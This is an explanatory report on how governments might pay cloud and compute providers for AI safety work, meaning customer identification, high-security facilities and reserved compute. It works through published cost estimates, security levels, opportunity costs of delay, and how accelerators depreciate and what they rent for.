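# Paying cloud and compute providers for AI safety capacity

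## What compute providers would be paid to do

Advanced AI systems need large amounts of computing power ("compute") for training and everyday use. Data centers supply it with accelerators, chips built for AI workloads, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A compute provider is a company that owns or operates data centers and rents out their compute. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

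AI governance researchers have proposed that compute providers identify their customers, keep records of what each one uses, protect AI models against theft and set some compute aside for safety work. Here, "safety-relevant capacity" means the monitoring, secure infrastructure and computing power that a provider supplies to reduce risks from AI. Researchers have written far more about these duties than about the cost of carrying them out.

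### How developers get their computing power

Some AI developers, such as Google and Meta, build their own data centers and train their models in them. Others rent computing capacity, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes two ways to do so. Small users pay a posted price per GPU-hour. Large users negotiate contracts, typically committing to a minimum yearly spend in return for dedicated capacity and tighter security, and outsiders often do not learn the price.

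In a partnership, which falls between owning and renting, a developer buys much of its compute from a company that has also invested in it. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which as of January 2026 ran its models largely on Amazon's cloud.

When a government pays for rented computing, it can check the price against a contract and an invoice, but a company that uses its own data center pays no outside price to check. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider and a developer inside one firm, or tied by investment, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They would still apply the duties to in-house computing, since a company could otherwise escape them by not calling itself a customer.

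### Why regulators look to the provider

Most frontier AI development happens inside private companies, and governments learn about it largely from what those companies choose to report. Compute providers are a second source of information because they already record, for billing, how many accelerators each customer has and for how many hours. Multiplying those two numbers by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization rate gives a rough estimate of how much computation the customer could have done.

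Very large training runs are hard to hide from that estimate. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. By Heim and colleagues' figures, a customer would need tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 accelerators for about three months to reach it. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that orders anywhere near this size usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

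There are also few providers to deal with. The three largest hold 65% of the global cloud market, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, and each serves several AI developers. A provider can act on what it learns by switching off rented access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country. Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks report suspicious transactions.

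The approach covers only large users of compute, and Egan and Heim accept that some smaller models with worrying biological or cyber uses would fall below any sensible threshold. A customer might also stay under the threshold by splitting one training run among several providers, much as money launderers split deposits to avoid a bank's reporting limit.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

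Heim and colleagues divide the provider's duties into four roles. A concrete task for each gives the idea:

- As a securer, the provider isolates each customer's workloads from everyone else's, so that an intruder in one account cannot copy another customer's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).
- As a record keeper, it retains logs of how much compute each customer used and when, which investigators can consult after an accident.
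- As a verifier, it compares what a customer says it is running with what the hardware shows. A customer who claims to be training several small models should not produce the network traffic of one enormous run.
- As an enforcer, it withholds a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a planned training run.

Providers could do some of this now, since they already keep usage records and close the accounts of customers who break their terms. Verification is less settled. Researchers have trained software to recognize types of AI workload from hardware measurements, and in one line of work it distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to commercial data centers, because the researchers mostly generated the workloads themselves on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be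 too high if every false alarm reaches a regulator. Providers also cannot currently check which data went into a model, or which safety tests a developer ran, without looking at the customer's code or data.

A contract for customer identification and usage logs could specify a result, but a contract today for workload classification could probably specify only a method and an honest effort.

### Three products

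A buyer needs something with a quantity and a price, which a role does not have. Payment is easier to think about if the work is divided into three products: monitoring, secure infrastructure and reserved compute. Enforcement does not need a separate product, because closing an account takes little labor and costs the provider mainly the lost sale.

Monitoring combines customer identification, usage records and workload classification. Egan and Heim say identification might involve collecting proof of incorporation, directors' names and the identity of anyone who ultimately owns or controls the customer, then checking these against government registries. The provider would then watch for customers nearing the compute threshold, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of it.

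The benefits of monitoring go mostly to people outside the contract. The public gains protection against misuse, and rival developers gain some assurance that everyone is following the same rules. The customer gives up some confidentiality and gets little back, so a provider that monitors closely risks losing business to one that asks fewer questions. Banks had a similar unpaid duty to file reports under the Bank Secrecy Act. US regulators did not enforce it from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. This is some evidence against the argument that governments must pay for monitoring, since reporting rose after a fine rather than a subsidy.

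Secure infrastructure is different because the developer wants it too. A stolen model is a lost investment, and providers compete partly on how well they protect their customers. The market therefore supplies a fair amount of security, up to roughly what a theft would cost the developer, but it doesn't account for the harm to others if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues judge that good commercial practice stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wrote in a report on automated AI research that AI companies could not yet prevent such groups from stealing their model weights. Paying providers can close only part of this gap, because developers control their own staff, passwords and access rules.

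Reserved compute is computing power set aside for safety research, model testing, or emergencies. The research includes alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In an emergency, the owners of a dangerous model might need to move it quickly to a more secure facility, or defenders might need large amounts of computing power to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

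Developers have commercial reasons to fund some safety research, because customers dislike models that misbehave. But a published finding helps competitors as much as the company that paid for it, and every accelerator-hour spent on safety research is an hour the company could have sold or used to train its next model. Emergency capacity is even harder to justify commercially, because it earns nothing while idle, perhaps for years, and is useful only in a crisis that may never come. The Institute for Progress describes a similar shortage in research on verifying how data centers use their chips. It says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem, and that lack of access to advanced hardware is a major bottleneck.

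### Who could pay

The four most obvious sources of funding are governments, AI developers, customers and donors. A government could pay from taxes on the grounds that the public receives most of the benefit, though this would give public money to some of the richest companies in the world. Developers could pay because their systems create the risk. People and businesses that buy AI services or ordinary cloud computing could pay through higher prices. Donors, mainly philanthropic foundations, could pay for particular projects, but they could also withdraw their funding. If none of these groups pays, the provider's shareholders bear the cost.

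The party that pays initially may not bear the cost in the end. A provider that isn't paid for a legal duty will try to raise its prices to developers, and developers will try to raise theirs. How much of the cost they can pass on depends on how easily their buyers can go elsewhere.

The main proposals offer little guidance on choosing among these payers. Egan and Heim set their compute threshold high so that the burden falls only on "operators able to absorb it". They would enforce the duty with penalties but do not propose to reimburse providers. Heim and colleagues want to keep the regulatory burden small and discuss licensing providers, but they do not propose a payment scheme either.

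International agreements on AI could give compute providers much larger duties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a favorable case in which inspectors monitor only the world's 50 largest data centers, but says much broader monitoring is more likely over time. It says the risk of dangerous AI activity will probably outweigh the cost of monitoring in most cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines chip tracking with limits on training, and its halt to development could last for decades. A scheme to pay for monitoring over that period would have to keep working through many generations of hardware.

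The Institute for Progress is more specific about money. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop verification technology, with AI companies and large cloud companies contributing hardware and donors funding prizes. It also suggests government contracts with AI companies that could include compute subsidies for alignment teams. These proposals would fund research and pilot projects, but not a provider's yearly costs for monitoring customers once a law required it.

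Most of these proposals assign work to providers without saying how they would recover the cost. The payment methods in the following sections come from other industries, such as telecoms, defense and electricity, and it is an open question whether each would suit compute providers.

### Costs, returns and what the buyer cannot see

Those methods rest on a few ideas from finance and economics, beginning with the difference between capital and running costs. Capital costs are what a provider spends up front on things that last, such as accelerators, buildings and cooling equipment. Running costs are recurring expenses such as electricity, staff and software maintenance. Carpinelli and colleagues identify physical investment as the most critical cost of a cloud business. Of the three products, monitoring is mostly a running cost, since it needs analysts and software on top of data that providers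 already collect. Reserved compute is mostly a capital cost, and secure infrastructure involves plenty of both. If a government stops paying, a provider can reassign its monitoring analysts, but it has already spent the money on accelerators for reserved compute.

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require, given the risk. Lenders and shareholders could put their money elsewhere, so a provider that only gets its money back has made a loss from their point of view. For example, a provider might buy $100 million of accelerators with a five-year life, at a 10% cost of capital, while equivalent compute gets 30% cheaper each year. Investors would need a $10 million return in the first year, on top of repayment of the original sum. If the buyer can cancel at will, the risk rises, and so does the return that investors require.

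Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At a yearly cost of capital r, a payment P that arrives in t years has a present value of P / (1 + r)^t. Suppose a government offers the owner of the example cluster $20 million at the end of each year for five years. The payments add up to the hardware's $100 million cost, but at 10% their present value is only $75.8 million, which leaves the provider $24.2 million short. To break even on the hardware alone, the provider needs about $26.4 million a year, or $132 million in total. If the government stops after three of those larger payments, the provider has recovered $65.6 million in present value and must recover the rest from whatever the three-year-old accelerators can still earn.

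These sums depend on the buyer knowing the costs, which it usually does not. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot easily find out. Egan and Heim raise it as a problem for enforcement, because providers understand their technology far better than a new regulator would, but it is just as much a problem for payment. Large cloud companies do not publish separate profits for their AI business, and many costs are shared. A guard may protect both safety research and ordinary commercial work, and a usage log may be used for both regulation and billing, so it is hard to decide how much of either a government should pay for.

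Suppose one provider can run a monitoring service for $2 million a year, another needs $3 million, and the government cannot tell which is which. If it offers $3 million, both accept and the cheaper one makes an extra $1 million. If it offers $2 million, the expensive one refuses, or takes the money and does the job badly. The government could instead repay whatever each provider spends, but then neither has much reason to spend less.

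## What monitoring, security and reserved compute cost

A government can narrow this uncertainty by starting from published estimates. These are fairly detailed for customer checks, sparse for high security and almost nonexistent for verification equipment.

Besides one-off and recurring costs, a provider faces opportunity costs, the income it gives up by taking on the work. These don't appear on any invoice, but they may well be the largest part of the total cost.

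### Checking customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, and published a line-by-line estimate of the cost. Each provider would write a customer identification program, a document setting out how it collects, checks and stores customers' details. It would apply the program to new foreign accounts, update it at least once a year and certify to the Department that it complies. It would also report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

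The Department put the cost to the whole industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because nobody knew how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on an assumed 25 providers. The high figure adds 1,812 telecom resellers, although the Department thought most of them do not resell cloud computing.

For anyone designing a payment, the cost per provider is more useful. The Department's tables give these amounts for a single company:

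| Task | When | Staff time assumed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Once | 2 manager hours, 10 lawyer hours | $1,806 |
| Writing the program | Once | 80 manager hours | $9,440 |
| Instructing foreign resellers | Once | 120 manager hours, 10 lawyer hours | $15,730 |
| Checking new accounts | Yearly | 20 minutes each, for 100 to 1,000 accounts | $3,894–$38,940 |
| Updating the program | Yearly | 36 to 104 hours per update, one to three updates | $4,872–$39,624 |
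| Certifying compliance | Yearly | 13 to 29 hours | $1,729–$3,617 |
| Reports on resellers and AI training | Yearly | 28 to 80 hours | $4,084–$11,000 |

A provider with all these duties would therefore spend about $27,000 on setup and between $15,000 and $93,000 a year after that, a negligible amount for a large cloud company. On these numbers, keeping the paperwork up to date costs about as much as checking the customers.

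The estimate is probably too low for the largest providers. It covers only staff time, at $118 an hour for a manager and $157 for a lawyer (twice the average wage, to allow for benefits and overhead). The Department says a provider would need a secure record-keeping system, but its tables leave out the cost of buying or running one, as well as the revenue lost when customers go elsewhere. The number of accounts could also push costs above the estimate. At about $39 per check, a provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would spend $3.9 million on checks alone.

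Egan and Heim instead propose checking fewer customers in much more depth. Suppose a provider has 50 customers near the compute threshold and spends 100 hours a year on each, tracing owners and following up on warnings. At the Department's hourly rate for managers, this would cost $590,000 a year. Workload classification would be extra, and its cost is much harder to estimate while the software is unproven.

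The government also has costs, and the Department of Commerce seems to have made an error in estimating them. It estimated that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, for a total of $409,200. Those inputs multiply to $1,023,000. The published total would fit four hours per official per notification. Both totals are small, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on the other figures.

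All of these are forecasts for a proposal, made before any provider had tried to comply with it. BIS, the Department's bureau responsible for the program, accepted public comments until April 29, 2024. The proposal's legal basis has since weakened. It rested on two executive orders, and President Trump rescinded the one on AI, Executive Order 14110, according to the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The duty to report large training runs and the requirements for foreign resellers came from that order, and they are the parts of the proposal that matter most for a payment scheme focused on AI. The basic duty to identify foreign customers came from an older order on cyberattacks, Executive Order 13984.

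### Five levels of security

Secure infrastructure has no single price because it depends on who is trying to break in. RAND, a US research organization, proposed a five-level scale in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines each level by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

- Security Level 1 (SL1): amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: organized cybercrime groups, and insiders such as a bribed employee.
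- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organizations.
- SL5: the same organizations when the theft is a top priority for them.

The lower security levels should add little cost. In a later report on protecting AI companies' research secrets, RAND noted that these levels match industry practices that most frontier developers might already follow. A government that paid for those measures would mostly be covering what companies had already decided to spend. The extra cost begins at the higher levels, and the Institute for Progress says that no commercial AI data center is close to SL5.

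*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what SL5 would involve. It is a preliminary draft by a nonprofit task force that consulted security staff from AI companies and government. It assumes an attack by roughly 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Meeting its requirements would involve all three kinds of cost.

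The one-off costs are mainly construction and equipment. Facilities would follow the US government's rules for rooms used to handle its most sensitive intelligence. That means radio shielding, entrances that admit one person at a time and shielded enclosures for the racks that hold model weights. Links between sites would need two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

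Most of the recurring cost is staff. People with access to the most sensitive areas would go through detailed interviews and intensive monitoring, and they would work in pairs. Staffing a single post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. At $118 an hour, the rate used in the customer-identification estimate, that costs a little over $1 million a year for one person at a time, and twice that for a pair. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting would be good enough. If it isn't, the government would have to do some of the vetting, and the provider would not bear that part of the cost.

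These security rules would reduce performance. The whole network would have no connection to the outside world. In the innermost areas, which hold the weights, staff would have to test and sign all code before it could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from copying the weights out over the network, but it would also slow legitimate transfers, and anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training a model across several sites might be infeasible under these rules.

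Security makes compute more expensive both by adding costs and by reducing output. If it raises the cost of a cluster by a fraction s and reduces its useful output by a fraction p, the cost of each unit of useful compute is multiplied by (1 + s) / (1 − p). In a hypothetical case where security adds 20% to costs and reduces output by 10%, the multiplier is 1.2 / 0.9, or about 1.33, but a buyer who compared only invoices would see just the 20% increase. The example cluster needed $26.4 million a year to recover its hardware cost, and the same output would now need about $35.2 million.

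Timing also affects the cost. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way. Thiergart and colleagues agree that a provider cannot add SL5 protections at short notice. Accelerators are the hardest case because chip designers need years to develop new security features, and paying one data center owner more would not produce them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, which seems better suited to costs that the industry has to pay only once.

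### The price of a secure building

At least one published estimate covers a whole facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 data center for inference, which means running trained models. According to the Institute for Progress, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million. RAND's researchers have high confidence that the design would protect model weights for a five-year operating period, and they say it needs no research breakthroughs.

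If those are upfront costs and the facility is worth nothing after five years, a provider with a 10% cost of capital would need about $10–13 million a year for the small version and $73–91 million for the large one. Running costs might be extra.

These numbers are estimates from a design study, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. They cover an entire facility, so they do not show how much more it costs than an ordinary data center with the same computing power. The design also saves effort by limiting connectivity, fixing the software and restricting physical access. Those limits are tolerable for emergency response or national security work but would rule out most commercial customers. A secure site for training would need far more flexibility, and RAND's estimate does not cover one.

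Amazon Web Services has announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI data centers for US government work, some of it classified. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, is pursuing classified work with Leidos, a defense contractor. The $50 billion figure does not isolate the cost of security. Most of the money in any AI data center goes to computing equipment, which a provider would have to buy even without armed guards and shielded walls. To find the extra cost of security, a buyer would need two quotes for the same amount of compute, one ordinary and one secure.

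### Equipment for verification

A government might also want devices that show what a data center is doing, for instance by tracking its power use. The Institute for Progress gives prices for the hardware researchers need to develop such devices. A single state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rack-scale system, in which dozens of accelerators work as one machine, can cost more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for prototyping might cost tens of millions.

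These prices are for the AI hardware on which the devices would be tested, not for the devices themselves. A power meter might cost very little next to a $3 million rack, while a tamper-proof module inside every accelerator might cost a great deal. Nobody can quote a dependable price for fitting such equipment to an existing data center because, as the Institute for Progress points out, most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes. The institute proposes a pilot data center partly to find out whether verification is possible at a reasonable cost.

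Running costs could vary just as much. One way to check a customer's work is to rerun a small sample and see whether the results match, which takes computing power in proportion to the sample. Another is to use cryptographic proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing anything else. The Institute for Progress considers the computing overhead of these proofs unacceptably high at present, but it may fall. Prize competitions paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs of this general type, and entrants achieved average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, with one category reaching 150 times.

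A buyer may also be unable to get verification and maximum security from the same building. Devices that report on a data center give attackers another way in, and the Institute for Progress recommends separate clusters for the two purposes. A budget that assumes shared hardware could therefore leave out the cost of a whole facility.

### Setting compute aside

The main cost of reserving compute is lost rental income. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a 100-megawatt data center filled with Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators would bring in nearly $200 million a month at current prices. That is about $2 million a month per megawatt. A provider that set aside 5 megawatts would therefore give up close to $10 million a month, or $120 million a year.

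This is an upper limit, because an idle accelerator uses less electricity and the provider may not have been able to rent out every machine. Rental prices should also fall as newer chips make the same computing power cheaper. Still, the lost revenue could be much larger than the cost of the hardware. At roughly $3 million for a rack of 72 chips, the example cluster's $100 million would buy about 33 racks. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so 33 racks would need about 5 megawatts. The provider could recover its hardware cost with $26.4 million a year, while renting out the cluster at market rates might bring in more than four times as much.

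Part of the difference between the market price and the hardware cost pays for buildings, electricity and staff, and the rest is profit in a market where accelerators are scarce. Few providers would volunteer to reserve compute if a government offered to cover only the hardware cost. The government would have to pay closer to the market price or make the reservation compulsory.

By the same arithmetic, inspectors who spot-checked a full 100-megawatt data center by rerunning 1% of its work would use about $2 million of computing time a month. That is far more than any one provider would spend on staff in a year under the customer-identification estimate.

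### The cost of waiting

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built their model, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to explain where companies choose to put data centers. It follows a new 100-megawatt facility over a 12-year life, adding up revenue and subtracting construction, computing equipment, electricity, staff and taxes. They then change one input at a time and see how much of the facility's value disappears. For a US site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, the losses include:

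| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |

Delay pushes back a facility's revenue, which lowers the present value of that revenue. The company has already spent money on land and construction, and it may be paying interest on loans. If it develops its own AI models, it also falls behind its competitors, and its weaker models attract fewer customers. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, which limits how much money sits idle, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect idle money to become a bigger problem as companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates. The chips could then lose value in a warehouse.

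The loss depends heavily on the cost of capital. If a delay moved the whole $10 billion back by a year, an investor who required a 10% return would lose $10 billion × (1 − 1/1.1), or about $909 million. The published loss of $543 million corresponds to a rate of just under 6%, so a smaller provider that borrows at higher rates could lose more than the model's estimate. The losses also rise unevenly, with the second six months of delay adding $190 million and the third $334 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and put more weight on the trends than on any single number, which seems right.

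Their model covers delays in permits and electricity connections, but a data center would lose about as much while waiting for security accreditation, the formal decision that a facility is safe enough for sensitive work. A six-month wait for a 100-megawatt site would cost $353 million, slightly more than the top of RAND's range for an entire enterprise-scale secure facility. A three-month wait would cost as much as 59 rack-scale systems at $3 million each. Slow accreditation could therefore leave a provider worse off even if the government paid for every shield and encryption device.

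The loss depends on how much of the site has to wait. If only 5 of the 100 megawatts need accreditation and the rest can open on time, a six-month delay costs closer to $18 million. The provider may not be able to rent out the secure part in the meantime, because letting ordinary customers in could weaken the assurance that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the facility. This should be quicker than waiting for a government office, but a government that is paying for the security might reasonably want someone else to check it.

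Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry, and instead to offer faster approvals in return for commitments from the developer. On their figures, saving a provider three months would be worth about $178 million to the provider, so the government could ask for quite a lot of monitoring and reserved compute in exchange. The offer works only where the government itself is causing the delay. A government can also make it only once per site, so it would suit the upfront cost of security better than the yearly cost of staff.

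### The bill so far

The confidence ratings in this table are rough judgments about how safely a buyer could use each figure in a budget.

| Item | Kind of cost | Amount | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification, one provider | One-off, then yearly | $27,000, then $15,000–$93,000 a year | Added up from Department of Commerce | Medium for small providers, low for the largest |
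| Customer identification, whole industry | Yearly | $270,672–$171.7 million | Department of Commerce | Low, as the number of companies is unknown |
| SL5 inference facility, proof of concept | Mostly one-off | $37–50 million | RAND, as reported by the Institute for Progress | Medium, from a design study |
| SL5 inference facility, enterprise scale | Mostly one-off | $277–345 million | RAND, as reported by the Institute for Progress | Medium, from a design study |
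| AI data centers for US government work | One-off | Up to $50 billion | Amazon's announced plan | Low as a guide to the cost of security |
| Rack-scale AI system | One-off | Over $3 million | Institute for Progress | High |
| Cluster for prototyping verification devices | One-off | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars | Institute for Progress | Low |
| Monitoring devices in an existing data center | One-off and yearly | No dependable figure | None | None |
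| 5 megawatts of reserved compute | Opportunity | Up to about $120 million a year | Calculated from Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Low, as rental prices change quickly |
| One-year delay to a 100-megawatt site | Opportunity | $543 million | Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Medium for the scale, low for the exact sum |

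## How AI hardware loses value

Carpinelli and colleagues note that accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data center. They also lose value much faster than the building around them. A government that wants compute reserved for several years therefore has to decide how quickly to pay for them. If it pays too slowly, the equipment may become unsellable before the provider has recovered its cost, but if it pays too quickly, the government has little left to withhold if the provider loses interest.

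### Failure, accounting life and market value

An AI chip's lifespan can be defined by physical failure, useful life or economic depreciation. A chip fails physically when it stops working or makes too many errors to be usable. Its useful life is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread its cost. Economic depreciation is the fall in its market value over a given period. These definitions can give lifespans that differ by years.

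Physical failure is usually the last way that AI hardware loses value. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster built from 128 used V100s, an accelerator that Nvidia released in 2018. The cluster ran for a year and served a 70-billion-parameter language model at a competitive speed. Used chips can fail more often than new ones, so the team took some fairly modest precautions. It stress-tested every card, rejected the weak ones and installed 10% more than it needed.

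The same chips had lost almost all their market value. A V100 cost $10,000 at launch and $60 in March 2026. Cao and colleagues found that their cluster made economic sense only where power was cheap, because newer chips do the same work with far less electricity.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the rate of economic depreciation as −(dq/dt)/q, where q is what a unit of capital is worth to its owner. This is the rate at which q falls, as a proportion of its current value. Part of the fall comes from ordinary wear. The rest comes from competition, as capital loses value when the frontier of technology advances, and loses it faster still when its owner falls behind the leader. The paper covers AI models as well as servers and doesn't estimate a rate for chips, but the V100 clearly lost most of its value to competition and very little to wear.

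### What the companies' accounts assume

Large technology companies generally use straight-line depreciation for servers, charging the same amount against profit each year. For $100 million of accelerators, the yearly charge is $33.3 million over three years, $20 million over five or $16.7 million over six. The company spends the same cash in every case, but a longer assumed life makes profits look higher in the early years and leaves a larger sum to write off if the equipment becomes worthless sooner than expected.

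Microsoft gives its policy in its annual report for the year to June 2026, and Amazon in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025. Analysts have compiled other companies' policies: theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, covers Alphabet; Hudson Labs, a financial research company, covers Meta; and Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* covers CoreWeave. The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Oracle's policy.

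| Company | Life of servers in the accounts | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four years to six in July 2022 |
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some equipment | Cut from six years to five for that equipment in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from three or four in the early 2020s |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Lengthened in 2025 |
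| CoreWeave | Six years | None known since its stock-market listing |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five at the start of its 2025 fiscal year |

Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI, and said the change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. Meta assumed a longer life in the same year, which according to Hudson Labs reduced its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and raised its net income by $1.96 billion. Some of the difference could reflect how the companies use their hardware, since Amazon rents out most of its computing power and Meta mostly runs its own apps. Still, an outsider cannot tell from these numbers how long an accelerator stays valuable. Microsoft's range of two to six years doesn't show which figure applies to AI chips.

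Microsoft's charge for depreciation, amortization and similar items rose from $21.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $38.5 billion in fiscal 2026.

### Are six years too many?

Critics say the accounts overstate profits. In an April 2026 article in Fortune, the analyst Brightman estimates the true life of AI hardware at about three years. He counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and its purchase cost spread over the years. The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, made a similar accusation against the large technology companies in 2025.

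Brightman's test shows whether buying the chip was a good investment, but not whether the owner should keep running it. If a chip earns $1 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run, the owner gains 60 cents an hour by leaving it on, even if that income will never repay the purchase price. Investors can therefore lose money on chips after three years while the same chips do useful work for six.

The companies reply that older chips move to less demanding jobs. A chip once used to train the most advanced models can later run finished ones or train smaller ones. TheCUBE Research accepts this argument and, in a version of its analysis in SiliconANGLE (2025), rejects a useful life of two or three years. But it expects Nvidia's faster release schedule to push companies from six years toward five, a change Amazon had already made for some of its equipment.

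Cao and colleagues' cluster partly supports the defense by showing that very old chips can run fairly large models. Cao and colleagues also say that data centers replace many GPUs after about three years, in line with warranties. But a replaced chip may go on to work in another data center, so the replacement time alone does not establish how long the chip has value.

### What old chips sell for

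Resale prices are a better test, because they show what a buyer would pay for the years a chip has left. The prices Cao and colleagues collected support the companies more than the critics. In May 2024, exactly six years after the V100's release, the team bought some V100s for about $215 each, or 2% of the launch price. A six-year depreciation schedule would therefore have ended at about the right time.

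Newer chips have kept more of their value. An A100, released in 2020, cost $12,000 at launch and $1,900 in March 2026, an average fall of about 27% a year. It kept 16% of its launch price, whereas straight-line depreciation over six years would have left about 3%. A used H100, a model released in 2022, sold for $18,500 after roughly two years, or 58% of its 2024 list price of about $32,000. Straight-line depreciation would have left 33% at that point over a three-year schedule and 67% over a six-year one.

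A chip's value between purchase and retirement is harder to observe. Cao and colleagues fit a curve, P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price and t is the chip's age. τ sets how long the decline takes, and a β above 1 means the decline speeds up with age. They estimate a β of 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. On those curves, the V100 would have been worth 61% of its launch price after three years and the A100 92%, with most of the loss coming later.

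I put little weight on the early part of either curve because the sales data do not begin until three or four years after release.

 

Buyers also seem to expect older chips to have fewer good years ahead. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small language model cheaply, uses mid-2026 rents of $3.25 an hour for an H100 and $1.29 for the basic A100. At those rates, a used H100 cost about eight months' rent and a used A100 about two. This comparison makes used chips look cheaper than they are, because rent also covers the server, electricity, building and staff. Prices also vary by country. In September 2026 a Chinese seller asked 3.4 million yuan (about $500,000) for a complete H100 server, or 40 months of the highest local rent, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* by SMM, a price-reporting service. SMM cautions that one quote does not represent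 the market.

### Rents that fell and then rose

Rental prices respond to shortages faster than resale prices do. At first, rental prices fell steeply. Barchart's *Stop Looking at Earnings*, an opinion piece from May 2026, puts the H100's peak rental price near $8 an hour in 2023 and 2024, and its later price at specialized providers at $1.49 to $1.99. It predicted a glut of computing power and further price drops.

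Rents instead rose for most of 2026. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) ("What GPU depreciation?") reports the increase to August, using figures from the data company Silicon Data. For September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), cites Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. October's figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Those for late November come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The H200 is an improved H100, and the B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

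| Date | H100, per hour | H200, per hour | B200, per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 peak | Near $8 | – | – | Barchart |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | – | Just under $5 | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| July 2026 | $3.25 | $4.00 | – | *Puro-2B* |
| August 2026 | Near $3 | – | $5.50–$5.80 | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 paid, $3.53 advertised | – | – | EconoTimes |
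| Late November 2026 | – | $6.53 | $9.52 | Sen for H200, EconoTimes for B200 |

These rows come from different indexes, so small differences between them mean little. In mid-October, the advertised price of an H100 was 29% above the price customers paid. S&P Global Energy, which launched daily price assessments in December 2026, says rents are hard to compare because they vary by provider, type of service and contract. A contract that linked payments to "the H100 price" would have to name an index.

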